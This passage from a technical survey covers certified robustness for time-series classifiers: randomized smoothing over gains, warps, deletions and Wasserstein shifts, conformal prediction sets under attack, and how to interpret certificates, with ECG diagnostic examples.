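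The conversion to DTW cannot have caused the gain either, because it takes place after the detector has made its decision. It changes the reported radius but not the alarms, so two defences with the same noise, percentile and threshold would have the same F1 score whichever distance they report. The advantage over the l_p defence must come from another difference, such as the noise level or how each defence summarises the noisy scores, and a fair test would hold these fixed.

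On UCR-1, most of the improvement seems to come from the noise itself. Smoothing raised COUTA's F1 score without an attack from 0.672 to 0.949, and the smoothed model scored 0.948 under attack. Differences between runs also make small gains hard to interpret. Without defence or attack, COUTA scored 0.675 on SMD in the main experiment and 0.575 in the attack experiment. That gap is about as large as the reported advantage of 0.112 on MSL.

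### Deleting samples at random

Smoothing with random deletions also tolerates changes in timing. The classifier labels many copies of a sequence, each with some elements missing, and a vote over those labels decides the final prediction. The certificate is in edit distance, which is the fewest elements one has to delete, insert or replace to turn one sequence into another.

Suppose the defender deletes each element independently with probability ψ, and an attacker has replaced k elements. With probability ψ^k, the defender happens to delete all the changed elements, and the attacked sequence then yields exactly the same shortened copies as the original. The winning class therefore loses at most 1 − ψ^k of the vote, and it keeps its majority if

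p_A − (1 − ψ^k) > ½.

With ψ = 0.9 and p_A = 0.99, this certifies up to 6 replacements. The same reasoning covers insertions, because the defender might delete the inserted elements. It also covers deletions, because the defender might delete the same elements from the original.

In *AdaptDel*, Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025) let the deletion rate depend on the length of the sequence, since longer texts usually remain recognisable with more words missing. An attacker who inserts or deletes words then changes the rate as well. The same problem arises when the width of the noise depends on the input. They handle it in their proof by directly comparing the rates before and after the attack. They find the worst possible base classifier by sorting the shortened copies by how many elements they keep.

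In four language tasks, the method increased the median number of sequences covered by a certificate by up to 30 orders of magnitude. The number of sequences grows extremely fast with each permitted edit, so for a text of 200 words and a vocabulary of 50,000, an increase of 30 orders of magnitude corresponds to only about five more replacements.

Unlike the DTW certificate, deletion smoothing can cover warps that lie far outside any l_2 ball Gaussian noise could certify. A one-sample delay takes only two edits, an insertion at the start and a deletion at the end, however much it changes the individual values. But larger warps soon require too many edits to certify practically. Speeding up a 128-sample recording by 10% by copying the nearest samples skips about 12 samples and adds 12 new ones at the end. Certifying this change requires ψ above 0.944 even with a unanimous vote, so the network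 would have to recognise the signal from about 7 samples without knowing when they occurred.

Edit distance is also unsuited to measured values because it treats two numbers as different however close they are, so a 1% change in gain counts as replacing nearly every sample. Deletion smoothing therefore suits sequences of symbols, such as event logs, better than raw signals. It may still suit raw signals from a sensor that occasionally loses or corrupts a sample.

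### Moving the signal's mass

The Wasserstein distance treats a series as a pile of material spread over time and measures the work needed to turn one pile into another. Moving an amount m by s samples costs m · s. For two series u and v whose values are non-negative and sum to 1, the distance is

Σ_i |(u(1) + … + u(i)) − (v(1) + … + v(i))|.

Many small displacements add nothing to the DTW distance with a warping window, but each one adds to the Wasserstein distance in proportion to its length.

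*Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data* applied a certificate for this distance, which Levine and Feizi (2020) had developed for images, to heartbeat recordings. The method adds Laplace noise to the amounts moved between neighbouring time steps. The Wasserstein distance becomes an l_1 norm of these amounts, and the certified radius is

ζ = (σ/(2√2)) · ln(p_A/(1 − p_A)).

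The certified radii are tiny. With σ = 0.01, as in the main test, and a vote share of p_A = 0.99, the certificate covers a distance of 0.016. Delaying the whole signal by one sample moves it a distance of 1, so the certificate covers a delay of only 0.016 samples. Certifying a one-sample delay at the same vote share would require σ = 0.62, which is far too much noise for a signal whose values sum to 1.

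The experiments averaged the scores of only 100 noisy copies. Even if every copy received a perfect score, they could certify a radius of at most 0.009 with 99.9% confidence at σ = 0.01. The paper reports 100% certified accuracy for radii below 0.01. This is difficult to reconcile with the ordinary networks' accuracy of 83% to 99.3%, because certified accuracy should count only correct predictions.

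In a second test, the group applied smoothing with σ = 0.1 to altered heartbeats that the base classifier had misclassified. Smoothing restored the correct class for some of the smallest attacks but helped little beyond a distance of about 0.06, a distance at which the altered heartbeats still looked almost the same as the originals.

### Comparing statistical features

*Adversarial Framework with Certified Robustness for Time-Series Domain via Statistical Features* (Belkhouja and Doppa, 2022) compares series by summary statistics such as the mean, standard deviation and skewness. An adversarial example must keep each statistic close to its original value. None of these three depends on the order of the samples, so a circular delay leaves them unchanged, but so does shuffling the whole series.

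The paper claims a certificate for the mean, under which the prediction stays the same if the mean of each channel changes by at most δ. This can't hold for a useful classifier. The sine in the running example has a mean of zero, as do a series of zeros and many series from other classes, so the classifier would have to return the same class for all of them.

The proof only supports a certificate against adding a constant offset to each channel. It compares a series with zero-mean Gaussian noise to the same series with noise whose mean is shifted, and bounds how large the shift can be before the most common prediction changes. An offset doesn't change the standard deviation, skewness or kurtosis, so the paper's bounds for these features don't follow from the proof.

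Even the bound for an offset has an error. It uses the Rényi divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are. For two Gaussians with the same covariance matrix Σ and means that differ by μ, it is (α/2) · μᵀΣ⁻¹μ, but the paper omits the inverse. For independent noise with variance 0.1, the printed bound is 10 times too large. The printed bound also shrinks as the noise grows, when it should increase at a given vote share. This may partly explain why Belkhouja and Doppa found that certified accuracy fell faster with more noise.

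The routine also treats the observed vote shares as exact, without a confidence bound. Oddly, if all noisy copies get the same class, it returns as its bound the offset the user chose for the test, which was 0.01 in one experiment. In that experiment, about 28% of the WISDM dataset of human activities received a bound of at least 1. As written, the algorithm can give such a bound only to series whose votes were not unanimous.

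Smoothing over the offset directly is simpler, because offsets are additive and the usual radius σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A) applies.

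## Prediction sets and average guarantees under random transformations

Most of the certificates so far are worst-case guarantees that the prediction for one input stays the same for every transformation parameter in a range. Two weaker kinds of guarantee are often easier to obtain. A probabilistic guarantee also concerns one input, but the prediction only has to stay the same with high probability when the parameter is random. A population guarantee concerns an average over many inputs, such as a classifier's accuracy on all the recordings a device will make.

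Suppose a classifier recognises a motor's vibration at every speed factor from 0.9 to 1.1 except between 1.049 and 1.051, where one frequency resembles a fault. If the speed factor is uniformly random over the range, the classifier is right with probability 99%. The worst-case guarantee is still false, because the classifier is wrong every time for a motor that always runs 5% fast. Tests can easily miss such a gap. A hundred random speed factors all fall outside it with probability 37%. Twenty factors spaced evenly from one end of the range to the other also all fall outside it.

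A population guarantee is even less specific, because it averages over recordings as well as speeds. An average accuracy of 99% could mean that every recording is misclassified at 1% of speeds, or that 1% of recordings are misclassified at every speed.

Randomized smoothing starts from a probabilistic guarantee, p_A, which the theorem of Fischer and colleagues turns into a worst-case guarantee for the smoothed classifier. In the motor example, most random speed changes would put a recording made at 1.05 outside the narrow gap, so the vote could still return the right class.

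### Certifying a classifier without a vote

Voting makes every prediction slow. Pautov, Tursynbek and colleagues (2021), in *CC-Cert*, avoid it by giving the base classifier itself a probabilistic guarantee. Certification still takes thousands of runs of the network, but a prediction takes only one. The method has four steps:

1. Run the network on the input x and compute d, half the gap between the two largest class probabilities.
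2. Transform x with 200 random parameters. For each, record Z, the largest change in any class's probability. If Z is below d, the prediction cannot change, because the leading class loses less than d and no other class gains as much as d.
3. Bound the probability of a larger change with the Chernoff–Cramér inequality, P(Z ≥ d) ≤ E(e^(tZ))/e^(td). The average over the 200 draws replaces the expectation E, and the method picks the t that gives the lowest bound.
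4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 30 bounds, take the largest and divide it by 0.9. Both precautions guard against an average that is too low by chance.

The inequality can be very loose. Suppose d = 0.4 and Z is 0.1 for 99% of the parameters and 0.9 for the remaining 1%. The true probability of failure is at most 1%, but the best Chernoff–Cramér bound is 34%, even with the exact expectation. Counting errors gives a tighter bound here. If 60 of the 6,000 random copies get the wrong class, the Clopper–Pearson interval limits the failure probability to about 1.5% with 99.9% confidence.

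The comparison reverses when no copy fails. After 6,000 successes, counting cannot give a limit below 0.12%, whereas the bound in *CC-Cert* can be practically zero. That low bound assumes that the standard deviation of e^(tZ) is about as large as its mean. If so, the theorem limits the chance of reporting too low a bound to less than 1 in 10¹⁴. A rare but severe failure violates this assumption. If Z is 0.9 for one parameter in 10,000 and 0.1 otherwise, all 6,000 draws miss the failure 55% of the time, and the method then reports a failure probability of almost zero.

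Pautov and colleagues tested the method on 500 images per experiment. They note that it works with any network, but that networks trained on transformed images typically perform better with it. *Towards Compact and Robust DNNs via Compression-aware Sharpness Minimization* (2026) applies the method to compressed networks.

### Accuracy when the population shifts

A factory that replaces its microphones may care more about the overall error rate than about any single recording. Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, bound how far accuracy can fall in such a case. Their classifier applies one random transformation to each input and returns the base classifier's answer, without a vote. For an additive parameter with Gaussian noise, a shift of average size ε lowers accuracy by at most

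ψ(ε) = 2Φ(ε/(2σ)) − 1.

Formally, ε is the Wasserstein distance between the two populations, the smallest average change that turns one into the other.

The proof begins with a single recording, whose shift θ moves the smoothing distribution from N(0, σ²) to N(θ, σ²). The probability of any event, including a correct answer, changes by at most ψ(|θ|) between these two distributions. The shift may vary between recordings, but ψ is concave, meaning that it rises more and more slowly, so the average of ψ(|θ|) is at most ψ of the average |θ|.

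For random gains with σ = 3 dB and an average gain change of 1 dB, ψ is 0.13, so a classifier with 95% accuracy on the old microphones keeps at least 82% on the new ones. This holds even if some new microphones are 10 dB too loud and most have not changed. An ordinary 1 dB certificate for each recording would not cover this case.

The method also needs few samples. A developer draws one random copy of each test input, and Kumar and colleagues estimate that a whole population takes about as many samples as ordinary smoothing needs for one input. They tested the method on CIFAR-10 with changes of colour, hue, brightness and saturation. Their colour shift multiplies the red, green and blue values by powers of two, then divides by the largest value in the picture. This avoids clipping and makes two successive shifts equal to one shift by their sum. The certified accuracy was often higher than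 an undefended network's accuracy under random shifts.

The theorem gives a bound only if the transformation accounts for the whole shift. If even a small share of the recordings changes in some other way, the distance becomes infinite. A developer who knows that this share is at most 2% can set those recordings aside and subtract two more percentage points from the bound.

### Prediction sets

A classifier can also express doubt by returning several classes. Conformal prediction chooses such a prediction set so that it contains the true class with a chosen probability, called the coverage. The common version, split conformal prediction, needs a trained classifier and a separate calibration set of labelled examples. For 90% coverage with 99 calibration recordings, it works as follows:

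1. Give each calibration recording a score that measures how badly its true class fits, such as 1 minus the probability that the network assigns to that class.
2. Sort the 99 scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold. (In general, its position is the number of recordings plus one, times the coverage, rounded up.)
3. For a new recording, compute the score of every class and include each class whose score is at or below the threshold.

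Suppose the threshold is 0.7, so a class needs a probability of at least 0.3 to be in the prediction set. If the network assigns 0.55 to a healthy motor, 0.35 to a worn bearing and 0.10 to a loose bolt, the set contains healthy motor and worn bearing.

The proof requires the new recording to be exchangeable with the calibration recordings, meaning that every order of the 100 recordings is equally likely. The score of the new recording's true class is then equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores, so it is among the lowest 90 with probability at least 90%. This holds for any network, but a poor network produces large sets.

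Coverage is guaranteed on average over the population of recordings, not for each recording separately. Prediction sets for recordings of a rare fault could omit that fault nearly every time while overall coverage stays at 90%.

### Keeping the true class under attack

An attack breaks exchangeability because it alters the new recording but not the calibration set. Gendler, Weng and colleagues (2022) found in *Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction* that attacks reduced the coverage of ordinary prediction sets on CIFAR-10 from 90% to about 30%.

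Their remedy, randomly smoothed conformal prediction (RSCP), averages the score of each class over many noisy copies of the input. If the score lies between 0 and 1 and its average is m, an attack of l_2 norm r can raise the average to at most

Φ(Φ⁻¹(m) + r/σ).

This is the Gaussian argument behind the certified radius, applied to a score instead of a vote. RSCP raises the threshold by the same rule, so any class in the set before the attack remains in it afterwards.

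Suppose again that the threshold is 0.7, and that the three probabilities in the motor example are averages over noisy copies. For attacks up to r = σ/2, the threshold rises to 0.85 and the set still contains two classes. For attacks up to r = σ, the threshold rises to 0.94 and the set contains all three classes.

The new guarantee is an average over the population under the worst-case attack. Even if the attacker chooses the most damaging change for every recording, at least 90% of the prediction sets will contain the true class, but the guarantee does not identify which sets will miss it.

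### From thousands of noisy copies to one

RSCP treats the average over a finite number of copies as exact, and Gendler and colleagues left bounding the resulting error to future work. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2025) reports a later finding by Yan and colleagues that correcting for this error makes RSCP return every class. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024) introduced CAS, which includes the correction and uses the whole distribution of the noisy scores to get a tighter bound.

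Zargarbashi and Bojchevski's own method, BinCP, replaces each class's average score with the share of noisy copies whose score is at or below a threshold τ. On the calibration set, it chooses the smallest τ for which enough recordings reach a share of, say, 60% for their true class. An attack of norm σ/2 cannot lower a 60% share below Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.6) − 0.5), or about 40%. At test time, BinCP therefore includes every class with a share of at least 40%.

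A share is a binomial proportion, so the Clopper–Pearson interval applies. This interval is tighter than those available for an average of arbitrary scores. The drop from 60% to 40% is the same for every recording, so the method computes it once, whereas CAS needs a separate bound for each calibration point.

RCP1, introduced in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2025), runs the network on only one noisy copy of each input. It applies ordinary split conformal prediction to these copies, with a target higher than the coverage wanted under attack. For 90% coverage under attacks of norm σ/2, the target is Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.9) + 0.5), or 96.3%. For attacks of norm σ, it is 98.9%, which requires at least 88 calibration recordings.

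Let β be the probability, over the random noise, that a new recording's prediction set contains the true class. An attack cannot lower β below Φ(Φ⁻¹(β) − r/σ). β varies between recordings, and we know only that its average reaches the target. But this lower bound is convex in β, so its average over all recordings is at least its value at the average β.

The table compares the number of noisy copies per input and the reported sizes of the prediction sets.

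| Method | Noisy copies | Size of the prediction sets |
|---|---|---|
| RSCP (2022) | about 10,000 | every class, once corrected for sampling error |
| CAS (2024) | about 2,000 | larger than BinCP's on CIFAR-10; all 1,000 classes on ImageNet at 90% coverage |
| BinCP (2025) | about 150 | still small on CIFAR-10 |
| RCP1 (2025) | 1 | similar to BinCP with 64 to 128 copies on ImageNet |

CAS does badly on ImageNet, probably because the correction must hold for all 1,000 classes at once, which widens every interval. RCP1's speed matters most for large networks. With a large image model, RCP1 takes under three minutes for 5,000 ImageNet pictures, while BinCP with 128 copies takes almost six hours.

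RCP1 gives up some stability for this speed. BinCP guarantees, apart from sampling error, that a true class in the set before an attack stays in it, whereas RCP1 guarantees coverage only on average over the noise, so the same recording may get a different set each time. The noise must be unpredictable, because an attacker who knew it in advance could break the coverage guarantee.

Zargarbashi and colleagues also extend the method to other average losses. In street scenes, they marked every pixel that might belong to a pedestrian, aiming to miss at most 15% of pedestrian pixels on average. Pedestrians filled 1.6% of the picture, and the ordinary mask covered 18.9%. Protecting against attacks with an l_2 norm of just 0.06 enlarged the mask to 25.2% of the picture.

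### Transformations instead of noise

Both 2025 papers say their methods work with any smoothing scheme, but they test only a few. The BinCP experiments use Gaussian noise, a form of uniform noise that allows the shares to be calculated exactly, and random bit flips in the binary features of a graph. Of these schemes, only the bit flips do not add noise to continuous values. For RCP1, Zargarbashi and colleagues derive bounds for general additive noise and test Gaussian and uniform noise.

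The same Gaussian argument applies to gains and other additive parameters, so they should need no further theory. With random gains of σ = 3 dB, an attack of up to 1.5 dB corresponds to r = σ/2. BinCP would again lower the required share from 60% to 40%, and RCP1's target would again be 96.3%.

Prediction sets also help with blur, where a certificate computed on a blurred signal does not cover the sharp original. BinCP can work forwards from the sharp calibration signals. Suppose the smoothing distribution for the variance is exponential with mean 10, and the true class has a share of 90%. After blurring by a variance of up to 5, the share is still at least 84%, so the method can use 84% as its limit.

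In *Guaranteeing Robustness Against Real-World Perturbations In Time Series Classification Using Conformalized Randomized Smoothing*, Franco, Spiegelberg and colleagues (2024) generalise randomized smoothing to arbitrary transformations and combine it with conformal prediction. According to the abstract, they demonstrate the method on a time-series classifier from an automotive application. They report that it was consistently more resistant than standard conformal predictors to several types and strengths of perturbation. They also bound performance in new domains by calibrating on changes of configuration in the training data.

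The abstract gives no figures and doesn't specify the transformations, the smoothing distributions, or whether the guarantee is worst-case or average. A worst-case guarantee for arbitrary transformations would need to handle those that do not combine exactly, such as half-sample shifts.

An average guarantee is possible for any transformation, even a general time warp. The developer applies one random warp to each calibration recording and then runs ordinary split conformal prediction. If the warps in deployment are drawn at random from the same distribution, the new recording is exchangeable with the warped calibration recordings, and 90% coverage follows. The warps don't have to combine, and interpolation is not a problem if calibration includes it too. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski draw a similar distinction between their worst-case coverage and the "probabilistically robust coverage" of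 Ghosh and colleagues (2023), which holds on average over the perturbations.

The average guarantee weakens when the distribution of warps in use differs from the one in calibration. If no warp is more than twice as likely in use as in calibration, the share of sets without the true class can at most double, from 10% to 20%. This limit would hold if a developer calibrated on speed factors spread evenly from 0.9 to 1.1 and the motors' actual factors were spread evenly from 1.0 to 1.1. If every motor instead ran at a factor of exactly 1.05, there would be no such limit, and coverage could fall to zero.

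## What a certified radius says about a transformed signal

The earlier gain-smoothing example certified that, for one recording, the smoothed classifier returns the same class at every gain from 0.61 to 1.64. The probability that sampling error makes this certificate wrong is at most 0.1%. Readers can easily infer more from the certificate than the theorem supports.

### One certificate, clause by clause

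The certificate applies to one recording. Another recording of the same word needs its own vote, and may get a different range or none at all. As Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) note in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, a certificate for a received recording must cover the original. If the range is symmetric in log gain, the same limits apply from the original to the received recording or back, because a gain of 0.61 undoes a gain of 1.64. The earlier Rayleigh range, from 0.27 to 2.08, is not symmetric, so if the routine computes it on a received recording, it includes the original only if the attacker's gain was between 0.48 and 3.7.

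The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier. The base classifier may be wrong at 5% of the random gains, and a gain of exactly 1 may be among them, so a developer who skips the vote and uses the base classifier alone has no guarantee even for the unchanged recording.

The theorem also applies to the exact vote, which a device can only estimate. At a gain of 1.5, the winning class's share of the vote may be as low as 62%. If the other 38% goes to one rival class and the device draws only 100 votes, the prediction routine of Cohen and colleagues abstains about 85% of the time. The certificate still holds, but in those cases the user sees an abstention instead of the certified class.

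A certificate guarantees that the predicted class stays the same within the radius, but that class may be wrong. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) stress in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* that a certificate bounds the distance to the nearest input with a different prediction, whether or not the current prediction is correct. Certified errors are common. In an ImageNet experiment by Zargarbashi and colleagues, ordinary smoothing certified 70% of the images at an l_2 radius of 0.14, but only 56% were both certified and correctly classified, so one certified prediction in five was wrong.

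A large radius doesn't rule out an attack either. Suppose the base classifier calls a motor healthy at every gain below 1.64 and faulty at every higher gain. The smoothed classifier labels the original recording "healthy" with a log-gain radius of 0.49. If a defective amplifier triples the signal, the smoothed classifier wrongly returns "faulty" with 98% of the votes and a radius of 0.61, which is larger than the radius of the correct prediction.

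"Every gain" means every constant factor in the range, applied to the whole recording, including the most damaging one. It does not cover volume that fades halfway through or peaks clipped by an amplifier.

The 0.1% is the chance that the routine overestimated p_A, not the share of gains at which the prediction fails or the share of recordings that the classifier gets wrong. Among 10,000 certificates, up to 10 on average may rest on an overestimate. A developer who wants all 10,000 to hold at once with 99.9% confidence can reduce the allowed chance of an overestimate to one in ten million for each certificate. With 100,000 unanimous votes, this lowers the largest possible radius only from 3.81σ to 3.60σ.

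### Units and comparisons

The radius of 0.49 allows the signal's gain to fall by up to 39% or rise by up to 64%, rather than change by 49% in either direction. This range is 4.3 dB each way, or 0.37 to 2.7 times the original signal power.

The choice of scale matters when a developer has to cover a range that someone else has set. Li and colleagues express contrast changes as a factor 1 + c and certify c within ±40%. In log gain, that range runs from −0.51 to +0.34, so a symmetric certificate needs a radius of 0.51 and also covers gains up to 1.67, beyond the required 1.4. For delays, the time a radius covers depends on the sampling rate. The earlier radius of 10.3 samples is 0.64 milliseconds for audio recorded at 16,000 samples per second, but 103 milliseconds for a sensor that takes 100 per second.

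Radii for different transformations cannot be ranked against each other. The earlier examples gave radii of 0.49 for log gain, 0.16 for log speed and 0.64 for l_2 noise. In other units, the gain radius is 4.3 dB and the speed radius is 2.8 semitones of pitch, so even their ratio depends on the units. Dividing each radius by its σ removes the units, but it also removes the information about the signal. The result is about 1.64 for both gain and speed only because both votes reached 95%.

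One certificate is clearly stronger than another only if it covers every change the other covers. A certificate for changes in gain and one for changes in speed each cover signals the other doesn't, so neither is clearly stronger. Even within a single norm, Cullen and colleagues note, a radius of 2 means little without context, because all the other samples might lie within that distance in one dataset and none in another.

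Certified accuracy over a stated physical range avoids much of this difficulty, because every classifier is then evaluated over the same range. Suppose one classifier recognises every recording and certifies each for gain changes of up to 2.8 dB, while a second recognises and certifies 60% of the recordings for changes of up to 4 dB and abstains on the rest. The first has the larger average radius, but its certified accuracy falls from 100% for microphones that vary by 2.5 dB to zero for those that vary by 3 dB, while the second's is 60% in both cases. A fair comparison therefore needs the same range and the same test recordings, and a curve over several ranges is more useful than one figure.

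### Changes outside the certified family

A certificate holds only for its own family of transformations. Adding even faint noise after an allowed gain change usually takes the recording outside that family.

A small error added to a transformed signal can greatly reduce a classifier's accuracy. On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues reduced an undefended network's accuracy to 56.8% with rotations of up to 10° and brightness changes of up to 10%. When the attacker could also add an error of l_2 norm 0.05, accuracy fell to 29.6%. Spread evenly over an 8-bit image, that error changes each pixel value by less than a quarter of one brightness step. The certified accuracy of their own classifier fell only from 70.2% to 64.2%, because their certificate covered the extra error.

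A certificate for warping and a separate one for noise don't together guarantee the prediction for a signal that is both warped and noisy. They often belong to different classifiers, because one classifier's prediction is a vote over random warps and the other's is a vote over random noise. The noise certificate also covers a ball around the original recording, and a warped recording may lie far outside it.

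Even a single classifier can satisfy both certificates and still fail when the changes occur together. Suppose its prediction stays the same as long as the gain change divided by 4 dB, plus the norm of the noise divided by 0.6, is at most 1. It then withstands a gain change of up to 4 dB or noise of norm up to 0.6 when each occurs alone. But a gain change of 3 dB with noise of norm 0.3 gives 0.75 + 0.5 = 1.25, so the prediction may change. The earlier joint certificate for gain and noise has the same trade-off, and at a gain of 1.5 it covers an added error of norm at most 0.18.

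A classifier may still do well on changes that its certificate does not cover. Li and colleagues tested their classifiers, built for blur, brightness, contrast and translation, on about 20 other corruptions, such as fog, snow and frost, at the highest severity. On CIFAR-10, their accuracy was 67.4%, compared with 53.9% for an ordinary network and 65.6% for AugMix, a training method designed for such corruptions. On ImageNet, the figures were 21.9%, 18.3% and 25.7%, in the same order. These results suggest that the training helps with more changes than the theorem covers, but they are only averages over the tested corruptions.

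### When the class ought to change

A valid certificate can still be harmful if the certified range includes changes that should alter the class. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this on handwritten digits in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. They examined a network with 87% certified accuracy for changes of up to 0.4 in every pixel, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Within that limit, they altered images until people read a different digit. To find such changes automatically, they looked for training images of another digit that came close to the original after a slight shift or rotation.

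The network agreed with human readers on 60% of the automatically altered images and on 12% of those altered by hand. Because its certificate was sound, it kept returning the original digit. Tramèr and colleagues also prove that finding a distance that always places inputs of the same class closer together than inputs of different classes is as hard as the classification task itself. Training can introduce the same error. Belkhouja and Doppa report that adversarial training with norm-bounded changes can lower accuracy on real time series, because some of the altered series belong to another class.

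Smoothing over gain or speed makes such mistakes easier to spot, because experts often know how large a change matters. An electrocardiogram, for example, records the heart's electrical activity, and doctors measure the height of certain peaks in it to help screen for left ventricular hypertrophy, an enlargement of the heart's main pumping chamber. *Computational modelling of the impact of anatomical changes on ECGs* applied three peak-height criteria to a simulated healthy heart. The table adds two timing examples with invented patient values.

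| Criterion | Limit | Example value | Change that reaches the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokolow–Lyon voltage | 3.5 mV | 2.91 mV | gain 1.20 |
| Peguero–Lo Presti voltage | 2.8 mV | 1.93 mV | gain 1.45 |
| Cornell voltage | 2.8 mV | 1.31 mV | gain 2.14 |
| PR interval, for slow conduction | 200 ms | 180 ms | speed factor 0.90 |
| Heart rate, for a slow heartbeat | 60 per minute | 65 per minute | speed factor 0.92 |

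The certified gain of 1.64 would raise the healthy heart's Sokolow–Lyon value to 4.77 mV. In the same simulations, a heart with a ventricle dilated by 90% reached 4.74 mV. A classifier that relied on this value could not both have the certificate and tell the two hearts apart.

If an amplifier reads 20% too high, the heart is unchanged, so the correct diagnosis stays the same. But a classifier that receives only the scaled signal can't distinguish higher peaks caused by the amplifier from those caused by the heart. Calibration solves this better than a wider certificate. *III SBC Guidelines on the Analysis and Issuance of Electrocardiographic Reports* require a calibration mark of 10 mm for 1 mV, which a developer can use to measure and remove the gain error.

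Without calibration, gain robustness has benefits and dangers. *An ECG–PPG Physiological Signal Emulator for Calibration and Validation* (Huynh, Tran and Tran, 2026) reports that signal amplitude biased an automated electrocardiograph's interval measurements and diagnostic labels, the kind of error that gain smoothing could reduce. But a fall in amplitude can also be a symptom. According to *Subtle QRS changes are associated with reduced ejection fraction*, Madias and colleagues found that patients with severe fluid retention lost an average of 54% of the voltage of the heartbeat's main spike, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. A loss one standard deviation below that average is 39%, which corresponds to a gain of 0.61, the lower end of the certificate. *When the electrocardiogram goes quiet* (Kordis) describes a patient whose voltage fell as the heart muscle swelled and returned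 to normal with recovery.

A fixed range that suits most patients can also be wrong for those near a limit. In *Electrocardiographic tracking of left ventricular hypertrophy in hypertension*, a man counts as having hypertrophy if his Cornell voltage is at least 2,800 microvolts. If his voltage is 2,790 microvolts, a gain of 1.004 takes it past the limit, so a classifier that follows this rule correctly must change its answer. Using a better network or more votes cannot then produce a wide certificate.

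Two changes that each leave the label unchanged may alter it when combined. The Cornell product multiplies the Cornell voltage by the duration of the main spike, with a limit of 2,440 mm × ms. A sample recording in *Evaluating ECG Criteria for Diagnosing Left Ventricular Hypertrophy in Anabolic-Androgenic Steroid Users* has a voltage of 18 mm and a spike duration of 100 ms, so its product is 1,800. A gain of 1.2 raises this to 2,160, and slowing the recording to 0.85 times its speed raises it to 2,118. Both together raise it to 2,541, which is above the limit. For this criterion, a joint certificate over the two ranges would be wrong even though a separate certificate for each would be correct.

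The timing limits vary. *Global Longitudinal Strain Is Associated with Mortality in Patients with Multiple Myeloma* treats a PR interval, the delay between activation of the heart's upper and lower chambers, as abnormal above 200 ms. *Abnormal electrocardiogram findings in athletes* (Finocchiaro, Zorzi and colleagues, 2025) advises further tests for athletes only when the interval exceeds 400 ms and exercise doesn't shorten it. *ECG Utilization Patterns of Patients With Arrhythmias* counts a heart rate below 60 beats per minute as slow but notes that newer guidelines use 50. A developer therefore has to choose the certified range for a particular task and population.

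Labels based on such limits are also imperfect evidence of disease. In *ECG Criteria for Left Ventricular Hypertrophy in Hypertensive Black Africans*, the Cornell voltage criterion flagged 256 of 1,125 people, but ultrasound confirmed hypertrophy in 28 of them. The criterion missed another 28 people who had hypertrophy. A classifier could reproduce these labels with high certified accuracy and still diagnose hypertrophy poorly.

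### Whether a certificate makes a system secure

Cullen and colleagues argue that today's certificates may amount to "security theater", because users may take them as protection against attacks in general. Their main objection is that both clean and attacked inputs can have certificates, so users can't tell from a certificate whether anyone has tampered with an input. An attacker who can see the radii also learns where searching is useless, so they recommend showing the radii only to trusted users. They also find research code too immature for secure systems. In differential privacy, a field that uses random noise to protect personal data, researchers found that programs based on sound theory could still be attacked through their floating-point arithmetic.

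The case for certificates assumes a limit on how much an attacker or the environment can change the signal. If the gain error always lies between 0.61 and 1.64, a certificate that covers this range, computed on the received recording, shows that the error did not change the prediction. Zargarbashi and colleagues describe the standard use of a certificate as accepting the prediction if the certificate covers the required range and abstaining otherwise.

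This rule excludes one cause of error, but it does not detect attacks or correct mistakes on the original signal. Cullen and colleagues accept that the prediction stays constant if the attacker respects the certified limit, so the dispute is mostly about whether such a limit is realistic. An engineer can measure the limit when it is a microphone's tolerance or a motor's speed range. But an attacker has no reason to stay within it, and can add noise to a delayed recording or choose a transformation that the developer never considered.

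An attacker can also exploit inputs that the classifier already gets wrong. *MRCert* (2026), which deals with attackers who cover part of an image with a patch, warns that an altered version of such an image can receive a certificate for its wrong class. The acceptance rule still works as intended in this case, because the patch did not cause the error.

Cullen and colleagues respond to the argument that partial protection is better than none by warning that calling it a guarantee may make users complacent and draw attention away from other defences. This is a good reason to describe certificates more carefully, but it does not make the bounded claim less true. They go too far in suggesting that the absence of a certificate is the only reliable information. As Zargarbashi and colleagues note, a missing certificate does not prove that an input is vulnerable. The routine may have drawn too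 few votes, or the worst-case bound may be too cautious for the network.

Methods that use the same word also differ in the strength of their guarantees. To save time, Zargarbashi and colleagues replace the full certificate with a quick test that runs the network 51 times per image, including the runs for the vote, instead of 2,000. The test's guarantee is an average over the population. At most 5% of inputs are both accepted by the test and given a different prediction under attack. Since the test accepted 56% of the ImageNet images, this limit would allow changed predictions in up to 9% of the accepted ones. A worst-case certificate with a 0.1% sampling failure probability gives a much stronger guarantee for each input.

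### What to report

A certificate for a transformed signal can serve as engineering evidence within its stated limits if the accompanying report gives:

1. the formula of the transformation, with the order of any combined changes, the anchor of a speed change, and the treatment of interpolation, edges and clipping;
2. both ends of the certified range in physical units, and the sampling rate where the range is in samples;
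3. the smoothing distribution and its width, and the number of votes for certification and for each prediction;
4. whether the guarantee is worst-case for each input or an average, and whether it starts from the original or from the received signal;
5. the failure probability, and whether it applies to one certificate or to all of them together;
6. the certified accuracy over the range, the accuracy on unchanged signals, and the shares of abstentions and of wrong predictions with certificates;
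7. the size of any additional error that the certificate covers jointly with the transformation;
8. the evidence that the correct class stays the same throughout the range, for the people or machines on which the system will run.
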